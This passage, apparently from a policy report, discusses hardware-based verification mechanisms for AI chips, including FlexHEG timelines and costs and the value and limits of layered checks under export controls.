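| FlexHEG added to existing machines | A prototype that measures power | None of the full design by April 2026 | 2 to 4 years, if it proves easy to fit |
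| FlexHEG built into new chips | A published design | None by April 2026 | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Licence-checking blocks | A published design | None by April 2026 | No specific figure |

In the longest estimate, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for frontier AI development. The second period would be longer if growth in computing power slowed, because the old chips would stay competitive longer.

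Aarne and colleagues similarly estimate 18 months to four years of development, plus about four years of deployment. If a serious effort began in January 2027, enough chips would have the mechanisms between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari estimates that governments' leverage over chip manufacturing, which now depends on a few companies, might fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. The hardware might therefore arrive too late for governments to require it.

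Petrie and Aarne suggest that an independent effort to produce a working FlexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little by the industry's standards. They roughly guess that developers would tolerate a 1 to 2% increase in data-centre costs in ordinary circumstances, and 5% if regulations required it.

### One layer, or false confidence

Baker and colleagues think hardware checks are worth building as part of a larger system that also relies on people. The system's six layers of verification fail for largely different reasons. For example, a government that can forge signatures with a stolen key may still be unable to silence its employees, and vice versa. If hardware checks and whistleblowers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 75% chance.

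Ansari, who also supports more research, warns that policies that ignore determined attackers may create a false sense of security and delay better alternatives. He advises governments not to pass laws that assume immature mechanisms already work. Confidential computing is a cautionary example because many users thought a valid attestation proved more than the vendors had promised.

These views conflict mainly when a government gives something up in return for the check. If a location check is added to existing export controls, a forged reply leaves the government roughly where it was, apart from the cost of the check and any inspections it cancelled. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that good enough monitoring could let governments relax some export controls, though they expect this to require extremely high confidence. If a government allowed a sale only because of the check, the chips would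 already have shipped by the time it learned that the owner could forge the reply.
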